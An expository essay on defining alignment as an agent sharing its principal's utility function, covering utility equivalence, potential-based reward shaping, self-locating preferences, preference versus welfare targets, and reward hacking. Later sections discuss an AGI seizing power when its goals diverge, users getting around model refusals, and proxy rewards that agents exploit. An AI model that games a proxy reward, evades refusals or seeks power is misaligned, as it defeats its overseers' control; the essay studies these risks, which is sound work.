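# Alignment defined as the agent having the principal's utility function

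## When do two utility or reward functions count as the same?

On the strictest formal definition of alignment, an agent (the system or person that chooses the actions) is aligned with a principal (the person or group it acts for) when the agent's utility function represents the same preferences as the principal's. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that its owner prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Two utility functions can represent the same preferences with different numbers, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Some changes to the numbers do alter behaviour, though, and which ones do depends on the choices the agent will face. Very loose agreement with the principal can be enough for an agent that picks once from a fixed menu, but an agent that has to weigh risks, or act over many steps in a world that may change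 around it, needs much closer agreement.

### From the best choice to every gamble

In the loosest sense, two functions match if they rank the same option highest. Suppose a principal values three options A, B and C at (1, 0.9, 0), and the agent values them at (1, 0, 0.9). Both choose A when all three are available, so watching those choices would never reveal a difference between them. But if A becomes unavailable, the principal wants B and the agent takes C, which leaves the principal with 0 instead of 0.9.

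The obvious fix is to require both functions to rank all the options the same way. Economists call this ordinal equivalence, and any strictly increasing transformation of the numbers preserves it. When outcomes are certain, two parties with the same ranking make the same choices, whichever options are available.

Two utility functions that rank the options identically can still lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one function assigns A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, and another assigns them 1, 0.2 and 0. A coin flip between A and C has an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions. Offered that coin flip or B for certain, someone with the first function takes B, and someone with the second takes the coin flip. If the principal has the first function and the agent has the second, the agent's choice gives the principal 0.1 less expected utility than B would.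 If the roles are swapped, the principal loses 0.3.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a designer scores a self-driving car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These scores rank the three outcomes in the order that surely anyone would want. But a drive with a 90% chance of going well and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 9 − 5 = 4, which beats staying parked, whereas a human stakeholder would probably leave the car where it is. The penalty for a crash is too small, since a crash would have to score below −90 for staying parked to come out ahead.

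Muslimani and colleagues measure this sort of disagreement with a rank correlation. When there are no ties, it equals the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the ranking by score agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For the three sure outcomes alone, it would be 1.

So the natural next step is to require agreement over all gambles. The classic result here is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for agents that act over time. It rests on four axioms:

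- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if someone prefers an apple to a banana, they also prefer a 30% chance of the apple to a 30% chance of the banana, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: for any option that lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the option itself.

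If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they have a utility function such that they prefer one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant.

It is easy to see where the uniqueness comes from. Let A be the best option, C the worst and B something in between. By continuity there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Then u(B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C), and so

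p = [u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)].

For the two functions above, p is 0.6 and 0.2. Two parties who agree about every gamble must agree on this break-even probability for every option. Once someone assigns numbers to A and C, the break-even probabilities determine the numbers for all the other options, so the only free choice is those two numbers, which set the scale's zero and unit. For example, the function (70, 50, 20) is 50 times (1, 0.6, 0) plus 20. Its break-even probability is also 30/50 = 0.6, and the two functions rank all gambles identically. This is called cardinal equivalence, and the definition of alignment needs it for an agent that acts under uncertainty.

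Some writers on alignment require less. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system in which a "manager" model questions a stakeholder and then writes a weighted checklist for "worker" models to follow. The paper calls such a system "functionally aligned" if its stand-in for the stakeholder's utility ranks the possible outputs in the same order as the true utility, and argues that optimising the stand-in then gives the same optimal policy. That is right if the system can pick the best output and deliver it. But the paper's objective is *expected* utility over outputs that vary by chance. Suppose the manager can give one of two instructions. One reliably yields a middling report, and the other is equally likely to yield a brilliant report or a useless one. As in the earlier choice between B and the coin flip, a correct ranking of reports doesn't determine which instruction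 is better.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make the general point that error-free comparisons between outcomes carry only ordinal information, which is not enough when the environment involves chance. Comparisons with errors can carry more. If people make mistakes more often when two options are close in value, and the error rate follows a known mathematical pattern, then the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart the values are. Muslimani and colleagues also build their score from rankings, but they rank probability distributions as well as single outcomes, so perfect agreement over all distributions would mean that the two functions are the same in the cardinal sense.

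### Rewards that come step by step

So far each outcome has had one number. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, designers usually attach numbers to single steps. The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A policy is a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. The return of a history is the discounted sum

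R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

and the value of a policy is the return it brings on average.

The return has the role that utility had above, so two reward functions are equivalent if the returns under one are a positive affine transformation of the returns under the other. Multiplying R by a positive number transforms the returns in this way. Many other changes to R also produce an equivalent function, because reward can be moved from one step to another without changing the preferences that the returns represent.

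It can be hard to see whether a given rearrangement of rewards is harmless. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at a goal. To help it learn, a designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward then nets +2 and a step back −1, so every back-and-forth nets +1, and the bicycle scores more by circling than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

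The cure is to charge for the way back. Assign to each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 from each state to the next, so shaping adds 3 to the reward for a forward step, subtracts 3 from the reward for a backward step, and leaves the total for a round trip at −2.

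The proof that this is harmless in general takes a few lines. Over n steps, the added terms contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. This leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) write in *Calculus on MDPs*. If the process runs forever, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero, and every history's return changes by −Φ(s₀). The agent does not control s₀, so every policy's value drops by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state.

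Since all policies shift together, the gaps between them stay as they were. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best under R falls exactly 2 points short under R′, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies along with optimal ones. (This assumes an agent that counts the whole future. If it plans only a few steps ahead, the end term does not go away.)

Reward functions related by shaping can look so different that comparing them entry by entry would not reveal their equivalence. Let V(s) be the highest value that any policy can reach from state s under R, and use V as the potential. The expected reward of an action under R′ is then the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, minus V(s). This is zero for a best action and negative for any other. So a reward function that gives 100 at the goal is equivalent to one whose expected reward is zero for every best action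 and negative for every mistake.

The usual source for this result is *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), though *Reward Shaping*, a set of 2025 course notes, credits Porteus with a similar one in 1975. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a shaping term never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. They also proved that shaping is necessary, in the sense that for any added term without this form, there are some transition probabilities and some reward function for which the agent will end up with a policy that is not optimal under the original reward. Other added terms may be harmless in some environments, but a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't count on them.

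The argument for the necessity half is roughly as follows. Suppose an added term F gives a total of 3 along one history from state s and 5 along another. We can then build an environment where the agent has to choose between exactly these two histories, with an original reward under which the first is better by 1. Adding F makes the agent pick the second. So a harmless F must give the same total, T(s), along every history that starts from s. Separating out the first step gives T(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γT(s′). If we define Φ as −T, then F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is a shaping term.

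The original proof needed any state to be reachable from any other in one step, which assumes the designer knows very little about the environment. A designer may well know that the agent moves on a grid and cannot teleport, and be unsure only about where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues showed that shaping is still the only safe addition under this kind of partial knowledge, provided that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, separate actions could lead to each.

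### Constants, endings and starting points

For utilities, adding a constant is always harmless. For rewards it depends on whether the process ends.

If a task runs forever with a discount factor γ below 1, adding c to each step's reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to every return. With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, every policy's return rises by 20. This is a case of shaping, with a potential of −20 in every state, since 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2.

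Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when the policy affects how many steps an episode lasts. Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches an exit, which it can do by a route of 5 steps or one of 10, and rewards are not discounted. With a reward of −1 per step, the returns are −5 and −10, so the agent takes the shorter route. Adding 2 to each reward changes the returns to +5 and +10, so the agent takes the longer route if it exits, but it would get a higher return by never exiting.

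In the proof above, the end term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer goes to zero. Skalse and colleagues therefore require the potential to be zero in every terminal state, and a potential of −20 everywhere breaks that rule. The constant would again have been harmless if the designer had kept adding it forever after the exit.

Shaping also lowers the return by the potential of the starting state, which is the same for all policies only if they start from the same state. Suppose the best policy from state X is worth 5 and the best from state Y is worth 3, and the potentials of X and Y are 4 and 0. After shaping, the policies are worth 1 and 3, so an agent that could choose where to start would switch from X to Y. Muslimani and colleagues proved that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the order of two distributions over histories if and only if both have the same distribution of starting states.

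Skalse and colleagues apply the same fact to reward functions. They consider a person who has preferences over all gambles between whole histories and whose utility function is the return. Two reward functions give the same preferences exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, shaping with a potential that has the same value in every starting state, and arbitrary changes to the rewards of steps that can never occur. Scaling multiplies the return by a positive constant and the shaping adds a constant to it, so the two returns are positive affine transformations of each other, just as equivalent utility functions are.

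### The same ordering of all policies

In practice people care about policies, which are all an agent can choose, and rarely about gambles over arbitrary histories. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and what they call S′-redistribution. They assume finitely many states and actions, an infinite horizon and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1.

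S′-redistribution is any change to the rewards that leaves the average reward of each action in each state as it was. Say an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the rewards for arriving there are 4 and 0. Change them to 1 and 3, or to 2 and 2, and the average is still 2. No policy's value has moved, because the agent controls the action and has no control over which of the two states follows. Rewards for impossible transitions are free to be anything at all, since they enter the average with weight zero. (Adding a constant does not appear as a separate item because, over an infinite discounted horizon, it is already a kind of shaping.)

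Requiring two reward functions to order all policies the same way is a cardinal condition, not just an ordinal one, because policies may randomise, so the ordering covers many gambles. Suppose an environment has a single state and three actions, A, B and C, with rewards (1, 0.6, 0) under one function and (1, 0.2, 0) under the other. Both functions rank the actions in the same order. But the first ranks "always B" above "flip a coin between A and C each time", which has an average reward of 0.5, and the second ranks it below.

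Having the same *optimal* policies is a weaker relation, which Skalse and Abate also characterise. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when there is a function ψ over states such that, for every state s and action a, the average of R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) over next states s′ is at most ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here ψ(s) is the best attainable value from s under R₂. The best actions in each state must therefore stay tied, and every other action must be worse, by any amount. With a single state and three actions, the rewards (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9) pass this test because the first action is the only best one under both.

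The two relations hardly ever coincide. Skalse and Abate show that, except with one state and two actions, there are always pairs of reward functions that have the same optimal policies but order policies differently. In the exceptional case, every policy is a mix of the two actions, so knowing which action is better determines the whole ordering. Because the relations differ, even unlimited observation of a principal who always acts optimally, and who uses every optimal action, can narrow down their reward function only to those with the same optimal policies.

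The rest of the ordering may matter even when the agent is trying to pick the best policy, because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, real learning algorithms often stop short of it. An agent that shares only the principal's optimum, and misses it, may settle on a policy that it considers nearly perfect and the principal considers terrible. In the one-state example, C falls short of the optimum by 0.1 on the agent's measure and by 1 on the principal's.

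### The same in one place and different in another

S′-redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so two reward functions related by it can disagree once those probabilities change. Suppose that an agent must either ship a parcel or store it, and nothing else follows. Shipping delivers the parcel safely half the time and breaks it the other half. The principal's reward is 4 for a delivered parcel, 0 for a broken one and 1.5 for a stored one. The agent's reward is 0 for delivered, 4 for broken and 1.5 for stored. With these odds both value shipping at 2, and they agree about every policy. If the chance of safe delivery rises or falls enough, one will prefer shipping and the other storing.

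| Chance of safe delivery | Shipping, by the principal's reward | Shipping, by the agent's reward | Storing, by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

With the good road, the agent stores parcels that the principal wants shipped, and with the bad road, it ships parcels that get smashed. No test of its choices with the old road, however long, would have revealed that its utility function differed from the principal's.

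Even a small change in the environment can do large damage. Let the agent's reward be 2 − d for a delivered parcel and 2 + d for a broken one. The average reward on the old road is 2 for every d, so all these functions are equivalent there. If the chance of safe delivery rises from 50% to 51%, the average becomes 2 − 0.02d. If d = 100, the average is 0 and the agent stops shipping, although the principal's own average rises slightly, from 2 to 2.04.

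Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For any true reward function and any target, some reward function is equivalent to the true one in the old environment and has average rewards that match the target in the new one, at every state and action where the transition probabilities differ. Skalse and Abate add that one such difference is enough to break the guarantee.

Shaping has the same weakness with respect to the discount factor. A term built for γ = 0.9 is 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent that discounts at 0.89 needs 0.89Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, so 0.01Φ(s′) is left over at every step. This leftover can be large because nothing limits the size of Φ. If a state has a potential of 1,000, the agent gets a bonus of 10 each time it enters that state. Skalse and Abate show that, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes at all, no equivalence that allows shaping at one discount factor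 can guarantee even the same optimal policies at another.

These are worst cases. Equivalence in one environment permits an arbitrarily bad result in another, but a reward function that somebody arrived at by a sensible method may be far less perverse. Skalse and colleagues also point out that the result relies on rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. If a reward may depend only on the present state and the action, it can't be redistributed among the possible next states. That restriction doesn't help the principal with the parcels much, though. A flat reward of 2 for shipping is equivalent to the principal's reward on the old road, and it stays at 2 when the road gets worse and most of the parcels arrive broken.

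A definition of alignment as having "the same preferences" must therefore specify the range of environments it covers. Positive scaling preserves preferences in every environment, and so does shaping, as long as the discount factor is fixed and the conditions on initial and terminal states hold. If an agent will work in environments not specified in advance, its reward function should differ from its principal's by at most these two transformations. If the rewards also differ by S′-redistribution, they are equivalent only as long as the environment's transition probabilities stay the same.

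### Preferences that no step-by-step reward can express

All of this assumes that the principal has a reward function to match. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, and Bowling and colleagues set out to establish exactly when that is true. The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern give a utility function over whole histories, but not a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

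To express utility as a discounted sum of rewards, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. It says that putting the same step t in front of any two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. The utility of a history that begins with t and continues with h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for step t and the discount γ(t) may vary from step to step.

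Some ordinary preferences break the fifth axiom. For example, someone might want fish one day and meat the other, in either order. They prefer meat on Tuesday if they had fish on Monday, but fish on Tuesday if they had meat on Monday. A non-negative factor can shrink a preference but can't reverse it, so no reward for single dinners can represent these preferences.

Risk aversion can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its principal dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It cannot do this if its choice depends only on the present state. In both cases, the solution is to expand the state to include what has already happened.

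A principal might also care about what the agent *would* do in a situation that never comes up. Two policies that differ only in that situation produce identical histories, so no reward function can distinguish between them. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assumption.

Hard limits raise a different problem, because a goal that includes one may have no utility function whose expected value represents it. Suppose a taxi firm wants as much profit as possible, provided that the expected number of accidents stays under some ceiling. It prefers a plan just under the ceiling to a more profitable plan just over it. If each plan is mixed half and half with a third, very safe plan, both mixtures fall under the ceiling, and the firm prefers the one that contains the more profitable plan. Mixing the same plan into both options has reversed the firm's preference, which violates independence,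 one of the four original axioms. Enlarging the state does not fix this. The firm's goal is intelligible, but there is no utility function for its agent to share, as the definition requires.

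## Does copying a person's utility function make an agent serve that person?

Suppose a ship is sinking and its lifeboat has one seat left. The principal's preference is "I get the seat", and the designers of the principal's robot copied that preference into it word for word. In the robot's copy, "I" refers to the robot, so the robot takes the seat and leaves the principal on deck.

In one sense the robot has exactly the principal's utility function. The problem is that the word "I" refers to whoever uses it. A preference about what happens to oneself is called a self-locating preference. Its object depends on who holds it, and there are two ways to copy it.

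### Utilities for a person in a world

Up to now, utility functions have assigned numbers to outcomes, meaning ways the world could go. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that this leaves out some of what people want. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which he is. Both want exactly this world. If one of them also came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, his new desire would be to occupy a particular position in the world, because he already wants every fact about it to be as it is.

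Lewis's remedy changes decision theory very little. It assigns utilities to pairs, each made up of a world and one of its inhabitants, and expected utility is calculated as before. For the lifeboat, let u(w, x) be 1 if x has the seat in world w, and 0 otherwise. The principal and the robot each judge a world from their own position in it.

| | Principal gets the seat | Robot gets the seat | Seat stays empty |
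|---|---|---|---|
| u(w, principal) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u(w, robot) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows come from the same function u. But if the principal has a chance p of getting the seat and the robot gets it otherwise, their expected utilities are p and 1 − p, so whatever one gains the other loses. Over those two outcomes, the robot's utilities are the principal's multiplied by −1, plus 1. Because the multiplier is negative, this is not a positive affine transformation, and the two have exactly opposite preferences between worlds.

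The designers can repair this by fixing the second slot to the principal, which gives the robot the function V(w) = u(w, principal). The robot then ranks all gambles over worlds as the principal does, and it hands over the seat. It now copies the *reference* of the principal's preference (that this particular person gets the seat) instead of its *form* ("that I get the seat").

Lewis discusses a proposal by John Perry that separates form from reference in the case of belief. A madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. His belief has the same form as Hume's, since each thinks "I am Hume". If Heimson convinces his psychiatrist, the psychiatrist believes that Heimson is Hume but not that he himself is, so he agrees with Heimson in reference but not in form. An agent should share its principal's self-locating preferences in the way that the psychiatrist shares Heimson's belief. The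 computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee for someone, which should want that person to have coffee and should not want coffee for itself.

For some preferences the difference doesn't matter. Lewis mentions a crusader who wants to live in a world without avoidable misery. Whether a world has avoidable misery doesn't depend on who x is, so u(w, x) is the same for every x, and the crusader's robot can copy the wish in either way. But Lewis thinks most of our desires are not like this. People want to be healthy, or to visit Swindon, and a robot that copies the form of those wishes will look after its own health and go to Swindon itself.

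### How selfishness might be stored

Even a competent designer could make this mistake by copying a preference out of a human brain, or by training a system to imitate whatever is there, because the result depends on how the brain stores the preference. Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* lists three ways to build a selfish agent, and the three agents differ in how they behave when copied.

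One is an agent whose utility depends on its own perceptions. A copy will care about the copy's perceptions, which makes it a rival.

Another kind of agent has a fixed utility function over worlds that includes a detailed description of the agent itself. This utility function is safe to copy because the description in the copy still refers to the original agent. But Dai points out that people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

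The last kind of agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. If a robot copies both the principal's current values and this rule for changing them, it may care about the principal at first, but it will stop when it notices that it has wheels, because the principal has never observed that about themselves.

Dai thinks that humans plausibly are, or once were, agents of the first or last kind. If so, even a perfect duplicate of the principal would serve the principal poorly. In the discussion below the post, Dai gives the example of an egoist who cares about their own perceptions and is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to give the other one 2 units, but afterwards the copy takes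 1 unit for itself, even though nobody has tampered with its values.

One reply to the post compares "I" to a file offset, a number that gives a location in a computer's storage. The same number on another computer points to different data. So an agent needs a pointer to the principal that works from the agent's own position, such as "the person who gives me instructions". This description is also self-locating, and it can pick out the wrong person. If a thief takes over the keyboard, the thief becomes the person who gives the agent instructions.

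### What the principal wants and what is good for the principal

Even once "I" refers to the right person, an agent might aim at either of two things. The *preference target* is everything the principal wants, including what they want for other people and for the world. The *welfare target* is how well things go for the principal. A robot with either target gives this principal the seat. But suppose the principal's daughter is on deck too, and the principal wants her to have it. A robot with the preference target then lifts the daughter into the boat, while one with the welfare target lifts in the principal.

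Economists have used the word "utility" both for what a person's choices maximise and for the person's welfare, so the two are easy to confuse. Sen (1977) explained in *Rational Fools* that if an economist sees someone choose x over y and defines that person's utility so that x has more of it, then anybody who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are an egoist or, in Sen's phrase, "a raving altruist". Utility in this sense summarises choices and need not measure how well the chooser's life goes. The definition of alignment uses the word in a similarly broad sense, so it requires the preference target.

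A welfare target would not do as well even if it took into account how much the principal cares about the daughter, as Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment shows. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he calls it sympathy if knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sympathy is part of welfare, so a robot with the welfare target can count it. Suppose the rest of the principal's life would be worth 10 to them, and grief for the daughter would take away 6. The robot compares 4 with 0 for death and still saves the principal. Unless grief would make life worse than death, sympathy alone can't explain the parent's choice, and commitment must explain the rest.

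Commitment doesn't always involve a sacrifice. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that for Sen the reason for the choice is what matters. Someone who gives money to flood victims may also feel better for it, but the gift is a commitment if they would have made it without that benefit. The robot can't tell whether this is so by watching them give, but it matters if the robot could produce the same good feeling for less money by falsely saying that the donation had arrived.

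A person may also follow rules that are hard to describe as goals. In his later article *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen argues that people can rationally follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. The principal on the ship may want the seat very much and still refuse to push past the people ahead in the queue, but a robot that copied only the wish for the seat would push past them. To avoid this, the preferences it copies have to cover how the principal gets the seat as well as who ends up in it. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) defends a similarly broad notion of preference, arguing against Sen that economists should keep a single conception of preference and then analyse the many factors that determine it. The definition of alignment needs something like Hausman's conception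 because it gives the agent only one function to copy.

Some philosophers hold that a person's welfare is simply the satisfaction of their desires, which would make promoting their welfare and satisfying their desires the same goal. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, objects that self-sacrifice would then be impossible, except through weakness of will. If getting what you value were the same as benefiting from it, pursuing what you value most could never leave you worse off on balance, and even a parent who drowned saving their child would have benefited overall.

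Darwall's own view is that something is good for a person if one should want it for them, for their sake, insofar as one cares about them. A person's good is therefore judged from the standpoint of someone who cares about them, while their values reflect their own standpoint, and the two can differ a great deal. Darwall says that some of what he tries to provide for his children will succeed, if ever, decades after his death, when hardly anything could benefit him. If a principal spends their savings on planting an oak wood, a robot with the preference target keeps watering the saplings after the principal dies. A robot with the welfare target might help with the planting because the principal enjoys it, but it has no reason to continue after the death. It would also have moved some of the money from trees to better nursing if that had made the principal's last years more comfortable.

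Harmful cravings seem to favour the welfare target, since a robot that wants whatever a smoker wants will fetch them a cigarette. But smokers often wish that they did not want to smoke. Sen proposed representing such wishes by a ranking of rankings, and *Amartya Sen's commitments* illustrates this with someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more. An ordinary utility function can also represent some of these wishes if its outcomes include the principal's cravings. Suppose the smoker's favourite outcome is to have no craving and not to smoke. If they would rather smoke than sit through a craving, the robot should fetch the cigarette tonight and help them give up later. If they would rather sit through it, the robot should refuse, even while they are asking. The smoker makes the same request in both cases, so the robot needs to know the whole ranking.

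The wish to do something oneself is also a self-locating preference. Suppose a principal wants "that I climb this mountain". A robot that copies the wish word for word will climb the mountain itself, because "I" now refers to the robot. A robot that wants only the principal to be at the top may carry them there. If the robot instead wants the principal to get there by their own effort, it may serve them best by staying at home. For the robot to have this preference, the outcomes in its utility function must record who did what, and every "I" in the wish must refer to the principal. If the wish is "that I have a garden which I planted" and the designers fix only the first "I", the robot will want the principal to have a garden that the robot planted, and will stop the principal from planting it.

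### Paternalism and servility

The obvious objection to the welfare target is that it is paternalistic. A robot that cares only about the principal's good will hide the cigarettes, forbid the climb if it is dangerous enough, and pull a parent out of the water against their will.

A defender can reply that running one's own life is a large part of living well. Darwall himself says that helping someone realise their values is almost always a significant part of advancing their welfare. So a well-informed robot would override the principal much less often than the complaint implies. But this treats the principal's control over their life as one benefit to be weighed against others. If choosing for themselves adds 5 units to the principal's welfare and the option they choose would subtract 6, the robot overrules them. The designers could add a rule that the robot may advise but never act without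 consent. That seems sensible, but the robot would then no longer be maximising the principal's welfare.

Someone also has to decide what welfare is. Darwall imagines a novelist who happily believes that their book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who care about the novelist could agree on all the other facts and still disagree about whether this illusion is good for them. So a designer could know everything about the principal's psychology and still have to make a value judgement before writing down a welfare function. Targeting preferences avoids this particular judgement, because if the novelist wants actual readers, the illusion doesn't satisfy that preference.

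The corresponding complaint about the preference target is that it makes the agent servile, because the agent will help the principal carry out their mistakes. There is a good reply for mistakes of fact. Suppose the principal asks the robot to cook mushrooms that the principal believes are harmless but the robot knows are deadly. The robot has copied the principal's utilities but not their beliefs, and the principal's utility for being poisoned is very low, so the robot refuses.

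A person's utilities can also be mistaken. Darwall describes a depressed man who prefers isolation and sleep to an evening with friends. He knows the evening might be better for him but doesn't see why that matters, because he doesn't think he is worth caring for. Someone who loathes himself may even avoid an activity because it would benefit him. An agent with an exact copy of either person's utility function would help the first stay in bed, or steer the second away from whatever would do him good.

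A common response is to aim at what the principal would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. That would help with many people, but more information need not help the depressed man, because he already knows that he would probably enjoy the evening. As Darwall stresses, he isn't contradicting himself either. He is wrong about his own worth. To correct his preferences, the agent would have to judge that he is worth caring for and act on that judgement. It would then be using the welfare target, with its paternalism.

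I doubt that either target is right for every principal.

### A malicious principal

A principal may want to hurt other people, and an exact copy of their utility function includes that wish. Having the robot promote the principal's welfare instead protects others only partially. The robot would have no reason to ruin a rival out of spite if the principal gained nothing from it, but it would have a reason to rob the rival if the principal benefited.

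Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine what this means for AGI (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. They suppose that an AGI could overpower humanity. If its goals differ from those of its designers, it may seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. If its goals match those of the people who control it, they could use it to dominate everyone else, a long plan they could not carry out with an AGI that pursued its own goals. Better alignment may therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover and increase the risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

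Friederich (2023) derived the risk of misuse from the definition of alignment alone, arguing that a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the definition alone doesn't establish this risk. It depends on whose goals the AGI shares, and if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody's morally relevant interests are ignored. Alignment also comes in degrees, and partial alignment might prevent an AGI from taking over without making it a dependable tool for a tyrant. An AGI that matches a tyrant's goals only at one moment is less useful to the tyrant than one that follows those goals as they change, though it may become misaligned later. They conclude that the tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse is an empirical question about particular techniques and circumstances.

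They think it is plausible for current techniques. AI companies train language models on human ratings, or on ratings by another model, to make them helpful and honest, and both qualities also make a model more useful to someone with bad aims. The companies also train the models to be harmless, which means refusing some requests. On the strict definition, a model that refuses what its user really wants is misaligned with that user, and in these cases the companies intend that misalignment. But users often find ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. Designers can use the same methods to give a model whatever goals they like.

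Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and consider only a few techniques. They see more promise in measures that could reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm.

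## How exact must the match be, and can it be achieved?

Even if a principal has a definite utility function, the agent's designers will not copy it perfectly. They will give the agent a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for the true one. Some theorems seem to show that any difference between the two is dangerous, while others show that a small error does little damage. These results are consistent because they measure errors differently and make different assumptions about how hard the agent optimises.

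### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Switching from one of these policies to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and an agent that does better on the proxy never does worse on the principal's true reward.

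*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the principal. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the principal.

The first proxy is safe only because the robot never decides at random whether to clean a room. Suppose it could also toss a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This policy has an expected value of 0.5 both by the proxy and to the principal. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 by the proxy and 1 to the principal, so the proxy ranks the coin toss above cleaning the kitchen, and the principal ranks them the other way round.

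Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable across all stochastic policies only if it orders them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy takes the corresponding action. If we plot each policy as a point with those frequencies as its coordinates, each reward function becomes an even slope over the points. When two slopes face in different directions, some change of policy raises the value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. This is impossible only when the slopes face in exactly the same direction, in which case the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

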